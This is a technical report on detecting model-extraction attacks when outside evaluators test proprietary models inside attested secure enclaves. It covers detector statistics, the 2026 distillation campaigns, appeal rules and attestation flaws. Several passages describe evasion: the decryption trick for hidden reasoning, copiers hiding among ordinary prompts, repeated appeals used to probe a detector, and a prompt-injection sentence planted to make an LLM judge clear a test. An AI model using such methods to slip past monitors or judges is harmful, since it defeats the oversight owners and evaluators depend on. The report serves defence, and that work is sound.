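The letter $r$ marks the training data and $a$ the account, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal. If each picture had only one feature, this would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Training pictures with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, compared with queries with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, would score $4 + 4 = 8$. The account's overall score is the average over classes, weighted by the number $|\mathcal{X}_c|$ of the window's $N$ queries that fall in each class:

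$$\mathrm{MS} = \sum_{c} \frac{|\mathcal{X}_c|}{N}\, d_c$$

Mei and colleagues tested ADD using borrowed photographs as the copier's queries. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, ADD missed none of the attack windows on four of five datasets, using windows of 8 to 32 queries. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it missed 11 percent with a window of 256 queries. PRADA missed about 95 percent on three of the five datasets.

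In a harder test on a digit classifier, Mei and colleagues took the honest customers' queries from a US Postal Service collection, whose pictures differed somewhat from the training data. ADD missed 8 percent of attack windows, and 14 percent when the honest customers sent only three of the ten digits. An evaluation that concentrates on a few subjects would send a similarly narrow set of queries.

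When ADD flags an account, Mei and colleagues return random labels to it. That cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy trained on existing photographs from 87 percent to 10 percent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Copies made by two attacks that generate their own pictures ended at about the same accuracy. In an evaluation, returning random labels after a false alarm would ruin the test, and the evaluator might not notice.

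All three methods are hard to carry over to large language models. They work because an image classifier has a narrow task and a well-defined set of training pictures, so an unrelated photograph stands out. A frontier language model trains on text about nearly everything, so few questions would be far from its training data. The assumption about honest users may even be backwards, because evaluators who worry about contamination deliberately write questions that are not in the training data.

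### Comparing the queries with ordinary traffic

A detector for language models can sidestep the training data by comparing an incoming query stream with *reference traffic*, a sample of queries that the owner or both parties accept as normal. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do this with MMD. A publicly available sentence encoder turns each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector gathers a window of queries $T$, draws $L$ random batches $R_1, \ldots, R_L$ of the same size from the reference traffic, and averages the discrepancies:

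$$s(T) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{MMD}^2(R_\ell, T)$$

The threshold comes from comparing pairs of batches that are both drawn from the reference traffic, which shows how large the discrepancy gets by chance. It is the value that 95 percent of these discrepancies fall below, so setting it requires no examples of extraction.

The experiments paired four extraction methods with ordinary queries in 14 combinations, using windows of 1,500 queries and averaging over 20 reference batches. The detector flagged every window containing only extraction queries and 0.3 percent of the honest windows. The false alarm rate is probably below the 5 percent that a 95th-percentile threshold would normally give, because the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more than an average of 20. The detector flagged 93.7 percent of windows in which a tenth of the queries were extraction queries,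 and 59 percent when the share was a twentieth.

The same experiments show that the older detectors transfer poorly to text. In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and 49 percent of attackers, so its alarm carried almost no information. SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of honest users and 15 percent of attackers. Both did better after Liu, Guo and Dong rebuilt them around sentence embeddings and 1,500-query windows. PRADA then flagged 77.8 percent of pure extraction windows and SEAT flagged all of them, but their false alarm rates were 7.3 and 13.6 percent respectively.

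The MMD detector needs many queries when extraction makes up only a small part of the stream. Liu, Guo and Dong found that when a tenth of the queries in each window came from extraction, the detector caught 4.8 percent of 100-query windows and 93.6 percent of 1,500-query windows. An evaluation with 5,000 items would fill only three of the larger windows.

The detector also depends heavily on clean reference traffic. In one experiment, extraction queries were mixed into the reference sample. When they made up 1 percent of the sample, the false alarm rate stayed at 1.1 percent. With 5 percent it rose to 62.7 percent, and with 10 percent to 93.9 percent, because clean traffic looked abnormal by comparison. With the 10 percent sample, the detector also missed every window in which a tenth of the queries were extraction queries, because those windows matched the reference almost exactly.

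The main reason for caution about the 0.3 and 100 percent figures is the choice of data. In one pairing, for example, the honest queries are sentences from film reviews and the extraction queries come from Wikipedia. A program that only recognised topics would do well on that pairing. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026) acknowledges that its own monitor detects a coordinated change of topic and can mistake a customer running benchmarks for a copier.

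### How three detectors did against language-model extraction

Liu and colleagues gave MMD, PRADA and SEAT a harder test in October 2026, in the same benchmark that compared ways of training a student model. Shuze Liu and Yushun Dong worked on both the MMD detector and the benchmark, so the poor results for MMD below do not come from a rival group.

The detectors were run on 1,000 queries from each of two extraction methods. The simpler method, SeqKD, takes its queries from a fixed pool. Four-fifths of the pool is prompts that people typed into chatbots, and the rest comes from eleven public datasets of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The other method, QEDKS, generates its own queries. It started from three seed questions, used templates to expand them into 498 more, and then wrote 499 follow-up questions based on the model's answers.

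All three detectors worked on sentence embeddings and judged queries in batches of 50. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 honest queries, using 16 batches to set the thresholds and the other four to measure false alarms.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
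| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch that came from templates and follow-ups, but almost none that came from the pool of natural prompts. PRADA was useless against both. The samples are small, especially for false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still clear all four one time in sixteen, so the zeros in the last column are very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The zero for MMD on SeqKD is stronger evidence, because if MMD caught one such batch in five, it would miss all 20 only about 1 percent of the time.

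The batches of 50 are much smaller than the 1,500-query windows of the earlier experiments, and larger batches might have revealed a slight difference between the SeqKD pool and the honest traffic. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liu, Guo and Dong found that windows containing only extraction queries were nearly always caught at every size they tried, down to 100. MMD measures whether two sets of queries come from different sources, so it finds little difference when a copier uses ordinary prompts as queries. Theorists have proved that for some kinds of function no efficient observer could do better.

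The result probably applies to more than one extraction method. Four of the six methods in the benchmark take their queries from the same fixed pool and differ only in how they train the student afterwards, so a detector that uses only the queries would receive the same input from all four.

It is less clear how much the undetected queries helped in copying the model. The benchmark's experiments on defences used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as student. The SeqKD student averaged 57.6 percent on six standard tests, and the QEDKS student averaged 63.3 percent. Liu and colleagues also scored how closely each student's answers resembled the teacher's, on a scale where unrelated sentences score about zero. The SeqKD student scored −0.02 and the QEDKS student 0.14. On these models, the method that escaped detection hardly copied the teacher's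 style.

With the Llama models that Liu and colleagues used to compare extraction methods, however, SeqKD scored slightly higher than QEDKS on the tests (61.1 against 59.1 percent), and their resemblance scores were nearly equal (0.34 and 0.35). So escaping detection doesn't necessarily leave a copier with a worse student.

### What each detector needs from the owner

| Detector | Compares the queries with | Needs from the owner | Tested on |
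|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | One another | The label the model gives each query | Images; text in adapted form |
| SEAT | One another | Ordinary data to train the encoder; some versions start from the owner's model | Images; text in adapted form |
| VarDetect | Training data, in latent space | Training data | Images |
| FDINet | Training data, by activations | Training data and the model's activations | Images |
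| ADD | Training data, class by class | Part of the model, and the mean and covariance of each class | Images |
| MMD | Ordinary traffic | Reference traffic, which need not be secret | Text |

An outside inspector could not ordinarily run FDINet or ADD, because no owner would hand over the activations or the training data. An enclave removes that obstacle. The model already runs inside it, so a detector there could read the activations, and the owner could load the training data in encrypted form without the evaluator receiving it. For ADD, the owner can compute the means and covariances beforehand and load those instead of the training images.

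The methods' computing requirements look manageable. Mei and colleagues estimate that ADD needs 64 kilobytes to store a typical account's window, and ADD added less than 5 milliseconds to each query. PRADA has to keep many past queries, which took about 30 megabytes for a customer who sent 6,000 pictures of traffic signs.

Secret inputs make it harder for the evaluator to approve the detector, though. The evaluator could read all of FDINet's code and still not know how the detector would behave, because that depends on anchors and a trained classifier that the owner supplies. An owner could choose anchors that make questions on a particular subject look abnormal. With MMD, both sides can inspect everything that affects the alarm if they use a public encoder and reference traffic that both have read.

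A detector for language models might work better if it used more of the owner's secrets, since activations could carry signs of extraction that the wording of the queries does not. But Yao et al. and Mei et al. tested their methods only on image classifiers. The detectors described here that have results on language models use only the text of the queries.

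## Why an honest evaluation can look like extraction

An honest evaluator's queries can look more like those of someone copying the model than those of an ordinary customer. AI companies and US agencies described several real copying campaigns in 2026. Many of the signs that revealed those campaigns also appear in honest evaluations.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, which targeted Claude's ability to write software and use other tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek conducted only about 150,000 exchanges.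 In some, it asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores needed to train another model. In others, it asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would pass censorship.

A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes a longer effort, in which six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If an owner blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case an owner had started to degrade them.

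A campaign against OpenAI in July was smaller and more specialised. It targeted the *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the copiers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, only four each on average. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link.

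*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent methods of copying a model. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

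Anthropic's newer defences therefore concentrate on protecting its models' reasoning. Customers who opened API accounts after August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history that its latest models use, which prevents one method of extracting earlier reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks requests for the reasoning, including those to translate it or write it inside particular tags. According to 许, the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of honest requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

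The 90 to 99 percent reduction that Anthropic announced in October mainly concerns reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives it as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens that copiers extract. OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) gives the success rate of reasoning extraction in OpenAI's internal tests as 54.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

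Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises, so its figure would also fall if some copiers switched to queries it does not recognise.

Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than the student scores suggest. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test a student before a real copier would have finished training it. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, students made from data that current APIs readily provide improved as much as students made from full hidden traces. But O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's experiments, students given exact reasoning stayed ahead of those given summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning. Both findings could hold if a longer round closes the gap.

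Evaluators often ask for the model's reasoning, and an owner that agrees to share it gives up much of the protection behind Anthropic's figure.

### Signals about the sender and signals in the queries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting single requests and detecting coordinated campaigns as separate tasks. Campaigns are hard to detect because copiers spread their queries thinly across many accounts. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

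Anthropic identified the companies behind the extraction campaigns mainly from evidence about who sent the queries. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, using links between them to remove whole networks at once.

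These clues are nearly useless against an evaluator that has signed a contract in its own name, and a dishonest employee copying the model would probably use the evaluator's account. Some of the usual warning signs would even count against honest evaluators. For example, a new account that immediately reaches maximum usage may belong to an evaluator that opened it to run a test.

| Signal in the 2026 reports | Kind | In an honest evaluation |
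|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts, shared payment methods | Sender | Absent, since there is one known account |
| Resellers and disguised internet addresses | Sender | Absent |
| Maximum usage from a new account | Sender | Common |
| Quick switch to a newly released model | Sender | Common, since new models need testing |
| Great numbers of similar prompts | Content | Common |
| Focus on one narrow ability | Content | Common |
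| Requests for the model's reasoning | Content | Common |
| Grading answers against a marking scheme | Content | Occasional |

Before the first query arrives, the owner can use what it knows about the evaluator to estimate how likely copying is. A public testing institute with a reputation to lose is a safer partner than a rival's subsidiary. But merely claiming to be a tester is weak evidence, since Anthropic lists security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-ups, as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

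A detector in the enclave has one advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's investigators. The evaluator's whole query stream passes through one place, so the detector doesn't have to link accounts that belong together among 20,000. But it must rely on content alone, and the content signals in the table separate copiers from evaluators poorly.

### How honest tests come to share the signals

Evaluators reuse wording because they need comparable results. A multiple-choice test typically puts the same instructions before every question and asks for the same answer format, so thousands of prompts may share most of their words. The prompt about expert data analysis that Anthropic saw in tens of thousands of variations was also a fixed template with changing details.

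Some tests repeat a prompt exactly. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer at least once, an evaluator must send the prompt about 3,000 times:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

Those 3,000 copies make about 4.5 million identical pairs. A detector such as SEAT, which counts pairs of near-duplicates, would raise an alarm unless the parties had configured it to ignore exact repeats.

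Searches for *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards, are harder to exempt with a simple rule. An evaluator may use a program that rewrites a refused request hundreds of times and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. People copied image classifiers in much the same way, by altering a picture slightly until its label changed. Both methods search for the boundary where the model's behaviour switches, so their queries cluster in the same way.

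Honest evaluators and copiers also both focus on narrow subjects. Anthropic reports that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into computers has to ask about the same subjects, and the most informative questions are likely to be the hard ones whose answers a copier would most want. Even DeepSeek's politically sensitive prompts resemble those in honest tests for political bias.

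Some evaluations have to use extraction queries. 新智元 reports that OpenAI had six AI models try to get its own systems to reveal their hidden reasoning. An outside evaluator asked to check the defences against this would have to do the same. A detector that used only the content of queries would correctly flag such a test, so the owner would have to exempt it by agreement.

The number of queries separates the two groups better, though far from perfectly. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three that Anthropic described in February, was 30 times the size of a 5,000-question test. But tests of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can be just as large. A test with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each, and 100 model calls per attempt produces 200,000 exchanges. A copier could also stay well below 5,000 queries, since researchers have trained student models on 1,000 in some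 laboratory experiments.

The type of answer a query requests may be a better sign of extraction than its wording. A prompt for a single letter produces poor training material however often the evaluator sends it, but a prompt for complete reasoning may produce good material the first time. A detector that gave more weight to prompts for complete reasoning would avoid flagging most multiple-choice tests. It would still have trouble distinguishing jailbreak searches and agent tasks from extraction, because the evaluator needs long answers for them.

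### What an alarm means when most evaluators are honest

When most evaluators are honest, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. For example, if a detector catches 90 percent of extraction attempts and flags 1 percent of honest evaluations, and we assume that one evaluation in 200 is an extraction attempt, most of its alarms will be false.

Out of 20,000 evaluations, 100 would be extraction attempts, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 1 percent of the 19,900 honest evaluations, or 199. Only 90 of the 289 alarms would be real:

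$$P(\text{extraction} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.005}{0.90 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.995} \approx 0.31$$

Even if the detector caught every attempt, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 31 to 33 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 82 percent, while a false alarm rate of 5 percent would lower it to 8 percent. The share also depends heavily on how common copiers are among the evaluators. It would be 83 percent if one evaluator in 20 were a copier, but just 4 percent if one in 2,000 were.

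Running the same detector on another part of the test would do little to show whether extraction occurred, because its errors on the two parts are probably not independent. If they were, a second alarm would raise the probability of extraction from 31 to about 98 percent. But a test that looked suspicious because of its template has the same template in the second half, so the detector will probably make the same mistake twice. To be useful, a second check has to use different evidence.

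The false alarm rate must also refer to a whole evaluation. Anthropic's classifier judges requests, and a rate just under 0.1 percent is very good for that purpose, because a customer who gets a wrongful refusal loses little. Suppose an owner told the enclave to raise an alarm whenever such a classifier blocked anything. If the classifier wrongly blocked one honest request in a thousand, at random, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 5,000-item test would be

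$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The real figure could be worse, since Anthropic presumably measured the rate on traffic unlike a jailbreak test.

An owner may still have good reason to act on an alarm with a 31 percent chance of being right. In the example, there are about 2.2 false alarms for every real one. An owner that cared only about its own losses would stop every flagged evaluation if it would lose more than 2.2 times as much from a successful copy as from wrongly ending a test. That could easily be true for a company with a leading model. It is less clear how much copying harms everyone else. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

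A false alarm could also seriously harm the evaluator if it led to an accusation. A wrongly flagged testing institute might lose access to other companies' models, and between rival states a false alarm could end the arrangement. Under a sensible agreement, an alarm would pause the release of results and start an inquiry, but it would not count as proof of copying.

### Setting the threshold without seeing the test

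To claim a false alarm rate of 1 percent, someone has to test the detector on honest evaluations. It takes roughly 300 without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, because if the true rate were 1 percent, the detector would still produce no false alarms in 299 honest evaluations about 5 percent of the time. Few evaluators have run that many tests, and those who have want to keep the items secret.

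The reference traffic has to consist of honest tests, not customer queries, even though owners have plenty of those. Compared with a sample of customers' emails and homework, a test about viruses would probably be flagged even by an MMD detector that works perfectly, because the two do come from different sources.

One source is a public *sibling test*, which covers the same subject in the same format as the secret test. Evaluators could use retired versions of their own tests or published benchmarks. This takes little effort, but small differences between the two tests can put the threshold in the wrong place, and nobody outside the enclave can check how closely they match.

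A stricter method makes the sibling from the test itself. Suppose the evaluator writes 10,000 items and sends them to the enclave, which splits them at random into two halves. The owner may read one half, and the other stays secret. The detector cuts each half into 100 batches of 50 and scores each batch. It raises an alarm only if at least seven secret batches score higher than every public batch.

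If the test is honest, the two halves differ only by chance. For a false alarm, the seven highest scores among all 200 batches would have to come from the secret half, which is slightly less likely than tossing seven heads in a row:

$$\frac{100}{200} \times \frac{99}{199} \times \frac{98}{198} \times \cdots \times \frac{94}{194} \approx 0.7\%$$

That limit holds no matter how odd the test looks, because an odd template or subject affects both halves equally. The calculation requires no customer traffic or examples of extraction.

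The method has two serious drawbacks. The evaluator must write twice as many items and give half to the owner, and the owner could train on that half to improve its score on the secret half. To prevent this, the owner would have to commit to a fixed version of the model before seeing any items. Even then, the secret half would be less useful for testing the owner's next model.

The other problem is that a copier could fill all 10,000 places with extraction queries. The random split would spread them evenly, so the detector would find no difference between the halves. The owner would then have to rely on reading the public half. Even with only ten extraction queries in the test, the chance that none landed in that half would be about one in a thousand. But someone would still have to recognise them, and copiers can use ordinary questions.

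For that reason, the parties also need a declared *test specification*. The evaluator states beforehand the number of items, the number of repeats, the template, the maximum answer length, and whether it needs the reasoning. A program in the enclave then checks the query stream against this declaration. Checking whether a stream matches the agreed test is much easier than judging whether it looks like extraction. For a jailbreak search, the declaration could include the rewriting program, so 500 similar prompts would be expected but 5,000 would not.

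A copier could declare 50,000 items with full reasoning in a specification and then follow it exactly, so before agreeing to one, the owner has to judge how useful the declared test would be for copying the model. The evaluator has to decide how much the specification should disclose. Describing the test as "multiple-choice questions in biology" probably gives away little, but listing the viruses involved might give away the test.

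The parties should fix the threshold and the rule for combining batches before the enclave receives the real items. Otherwise, an owner that disliked the evaluator could keep proposing new rules until one flagged the test. Ten independent rules, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate, have a 9.6 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The evaluator would also have an incentive to dispute any threshold its test had just crossed.

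### Appealing against an alarm

An evaluator that sets off a false alarm needs a way to clear itself without showing the owner its questions. It could appeal inside the enclave, where a language model that both parties accept would judge the case.

After an alarm, the evaluator would have a fixed time to respond. It could supply missing context, such as the program that scores the answers, or propose another question for the judge to answer from the query stream, provided it tests for the same thing as the original check. For example, if the detector had flagged hundreds of similar prompts, the evaluator might ask whether its declared rewriting program could have produced them all from 50 original requests. Both sides would have signed the judge's instructions beforehand, which is meant to stop the evaluator from using an appeal to carry data out of the enclave and the owner from using one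 to widen its search.

The burden falls on the flagged party because it has the evidence. An honest evaluator can usually explain why its test looks strange, and wants to. If appeals work well, the parties can also use a more sensitive detector. Suppose appeals clear 95 percent of the honest evaluators in the earlier example and wrongly clear 5 percent of the copiers. The 199 false alarms would shrink to about 10, while about 86 of the 90 real ones would stand. Roughly 90 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, up from 31 percent.

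This reasoning is weaker for extraction than for many other kinds of audit, because it assumes that a wrongful alarm always leaves evidence that would expose the mistake. An honest test and a distillation run can consist of the same queries and differ only in what happens to the answers later. A marking key shows that the items form a real test, but a copier who borrowed questions from a public benchmark would have the key too. An appeal can establish that the query stream matches its specification, but not what the evaluator intends to do with the transcripts.

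Repeated appeals are also a problem because each verdict gives the evaluator information about the detector. A copier could resubmit the stream with fewer extraction queries each time, or with a different excuse, and note what the judge accepts. If the verdict depended only on the share of extraction queries, seven well-chosen attempts would be enough to find the largest share that passes, to within one percentage point. A copier with a complete copy of the detector and the judge could learn this without appealing, so appeals reveal the most when the owner has supplied secret inputs, such as FDINet's anchors.

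A copier who keeps appealing might also be cleared by luck. If the judge wrongly clears a copier 5 percent of the time and each appeal is independent, a copier who appeals 20 times has a 64 percent chance of being cleared at least once. In the example, that would clear about 58 of the 90 copiers the detector had caught.

A public record that nobody can edit would make this behaviour visible. The enclave would log every alarm, appeal and verdict, with a short note on what had changed whenever an appeal succeeded. An honest evaluator's record would show an occasional correction that succeeded the first time, while someone searching for a way past the detector would leave a string of rejections. But the record comes too late if the twentieth appeal has already released the transcripts, so the agreement should also limit the number of appeals. With a limit of two, the same judge would clear just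 under 10 percent of the copiers.

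## Running an agreed detector inside an attested enclave

Thresholds and appeal rules are useful only if both sides can confirm that the enclave is applying them. The 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind is the best guide to how two organisations can do this, although its technical paper does not describe a detector for model extraction.

### The 2026 pilot

The pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these reserved prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would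 be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software the parties used to submit and approve code.

The enclave was a *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory the host cannot read. It ran on Google Cloud, using an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU, the kind of chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The processor had TDX, Intel's technology for isolating and encrypting virtual machines.

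In the simplest double-blind arrangement, both sides read every line of code before the enclave runs it. But the code that runs Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, for example, but not one that opens a network connection. Each side then reviews the rest of the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.

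The list restricts where the data can go, but not what the hidden code does with it. An owner could use only permitted arithmetic and still make its model answer more cautiously in the enclave than it does for customers. A detector needs stricter rules because its output leaves the enclave. An owner could use a few blacked-out lines to make the alarm depend on the subject of the test, so the evaluator should insist on reading the whole detector.

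The pilot did not fully meet even the looser standard. Gemini's code used proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken more engineering than the project could take on. Some code was therefore neither inspected nor on the list, and AVERI knew and accepted this. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But they cannot reproduce an individual build, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

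The evaluators had to trust Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, on each of these gaps. That may be reasonable for a non-profit working openly with a company on a first attempt, but a rival would have little reason to accept it.

The model's owner, Google, also had to trust the evaluator, AVERI, not to train a student model on the outputs. The general design of Trask and colleagues sends only aggregate scores out of the enclave, but in the first evaluation the enclave released full answers, which AVERI decrypted and its staff graded.

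An earlier pilot, in 2024, tested the procedure without any secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic used the openly available GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute five rows of a biology dataset. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an H100. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving code. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and a detector would give both sides more to review.

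### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to run a 5,000-item biology test and read the model's answers. The owner agrees on the condition that a detector runs alongside the model. Each side would make its own checks at every step except the test run.

| Step | The owner checks | The evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a plan | What the evaluator will receive, and how the detector works | That the owner will receive one bit, and that the detector has no hidden parts |
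| Build the software | That its own build has the agreed fingerprint | The same |
| Start the enclave | That the attestation report is genuine and fresh, and matches the agreed fingerprints | The same |
| Load the secrets | That only this enclave can decrypt the weights | That only this enclave can decrypt the test, and that the weights are the ones the owner committed to |
| Run the test | Nothing | Nothing |
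| Release the results | The enclave's signature on the alarm | The enclave's signature on the scores and answers |
| Shut down | The signed total of queries used so far | The same |

The *co-signed plan* lists every step of the computation, with its inputs, the exact code or prompt to run, and where the output goes. In this example, one step would compare the queries with the declared test specification, another would turn them into embeddings, and a third would compute their distance from the reference traffic. The last step would be a few lines of ordinary code that can output only 0 or 1. This limits each run's output to one bit even if the parties have misjudged an earlier step.

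The fingerprint has to cover everything that can change the enclave's behaviour, which is easy to get wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a system that Meta built to run AI features on encrypted messages and found 28 problems before launch, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

One problem was that the system read a configuration file after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have added a line to that file to load a malicious program, and the attestation report would still have looked valid. Another was that the fingerprint didn't cover the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so the host could have invented a device with permission to read the enclave's memory. Meta fixed both.

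A carelessly designed detector could easily have the first flaw. If its threshold or reference traffic were stored in a separate settings file, someone could turn the detector off, or make it flag everything, without changing the fingerprint.

The attestation report also needs careful checking. WhatsApp's software trusted the security patch level stated in the report instead of the level in AMD's signed certificate, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have passed it off as new. The reports also lacked a fresh random number from the user, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely.

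Each side has to verify the GPU separately, because the GPU produces its own report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Models too large for one GPU also rely on links between GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems, a user cannot yet verify the program that manages those links. The pilot avoided this problem by using a single GPU, but the largest models don't fit on one.

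Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, recommends that the model's owner release the key to the weights only after verifying the attestation report. The evaluator would likewise load its test only after verifying the report. The owner should commit to a fingerprint of the weights before the test arrives, so that it cannot swap in another model. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed fingerprint could match two models that behave differently, for example if the program takes it too early in the loading process. Even a good fingerprint does not prove that customers use the same model. To prove that, the owner would also have to attest its public service.

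The detector can read all 5,000 queries before any answer leaves the enclave. This is an advantage over an ordinary API, which has to reply within seconds, often before there are enough queries to reveal a pattern. The approach works even for an automated jailbreak search if the program that rewrites the prompts also runs inside the enclave, but it doesn't work for a human tester who has to read each answer before writing the next question.

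If the detector finds nothing, the evaluator receives its results and the owner receives a 0. If it finds something, the owner receives a 1 and the results stay inside the enclave during any appeal. The enclave should release results only after the owner confirms receiving the bit. Otherwise, an evaluator that controlled the network could let its results through and block a 1 from reaching the owner.

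Finally, the enclave deletes its data and shuts down.

### A statistical detector or a language model

Companies already use enclaves to classify private text. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that sorts encrypted transcripts from Google's Recorder app into categories such as reminders and business meetings. A key store inside an enclave controls which programs can decrypt the transcripts. An extraction detector could work in much the same way, but unlike Recorder's users, an evaluator who is extracting the model may try to fool the classifier.

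The parties could choose either a statistical detector, such as MMD, or a language model with written instructions. MMD is easier to approve because its code is short, its encoder can be public, and both sides can run it on any text to see the score. But it misses extraction queries that resemble ordinary prompts, as the benchmark by Liu and colleagues showed.

A language model given the queries, the specification and the evaluator's marking program could use evidence that MMD cannot, such as a mismatch between what the queries request and what the program marks. Suppose 2,000 questions ask for complete worked reasoning, but the program checks only the final letter. The test doesn't need that reasoning, but someone trying to copy the model would find it valuable.

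Nobody can tell from a language model's weights how it will classify an unseen test, so the parties would have to try the model on public tests and hope it behaves similarly on the secret one.

An evaluator could also attack the judge through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in the text a model reads. A test item might include a sentence telling the judge to classify everything as harmless. Such attacks seldom work on the first attempt, but if the judge's weights are public, the evaluator can practise on an identical copy beforehand until it finds an injection that works.

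Screening for injections is especially hard in a safety test. Jailbreak prompts routinely tell a model to ignore its instructions, so a filter that looked for such text would flag many honest evaluations.

If the judge's weights were secret, the evaluator could not practise injections on a copy. But at least one side would then have to trust a model it could not inspect, and the model's supplier could have trained it to raise the alarm whenever the test covered a certain subject. The parties could reduce both risks by using five judges from different suppliers and raising the alarm only if at least three agreed. An injection would then have to fool at least three judges to suppress an alarm that all five would otherwise have raised, and a supplier would need the cooperation of two others to leak information through the alarm.

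Five judges would also need a lot of memory. A model with 31 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 62 of the 80 gigabytes on the pilot's GPU. The enclave could use compressed versions of the judges, or run them one at a time after the test, since the answers are held until then anyway.
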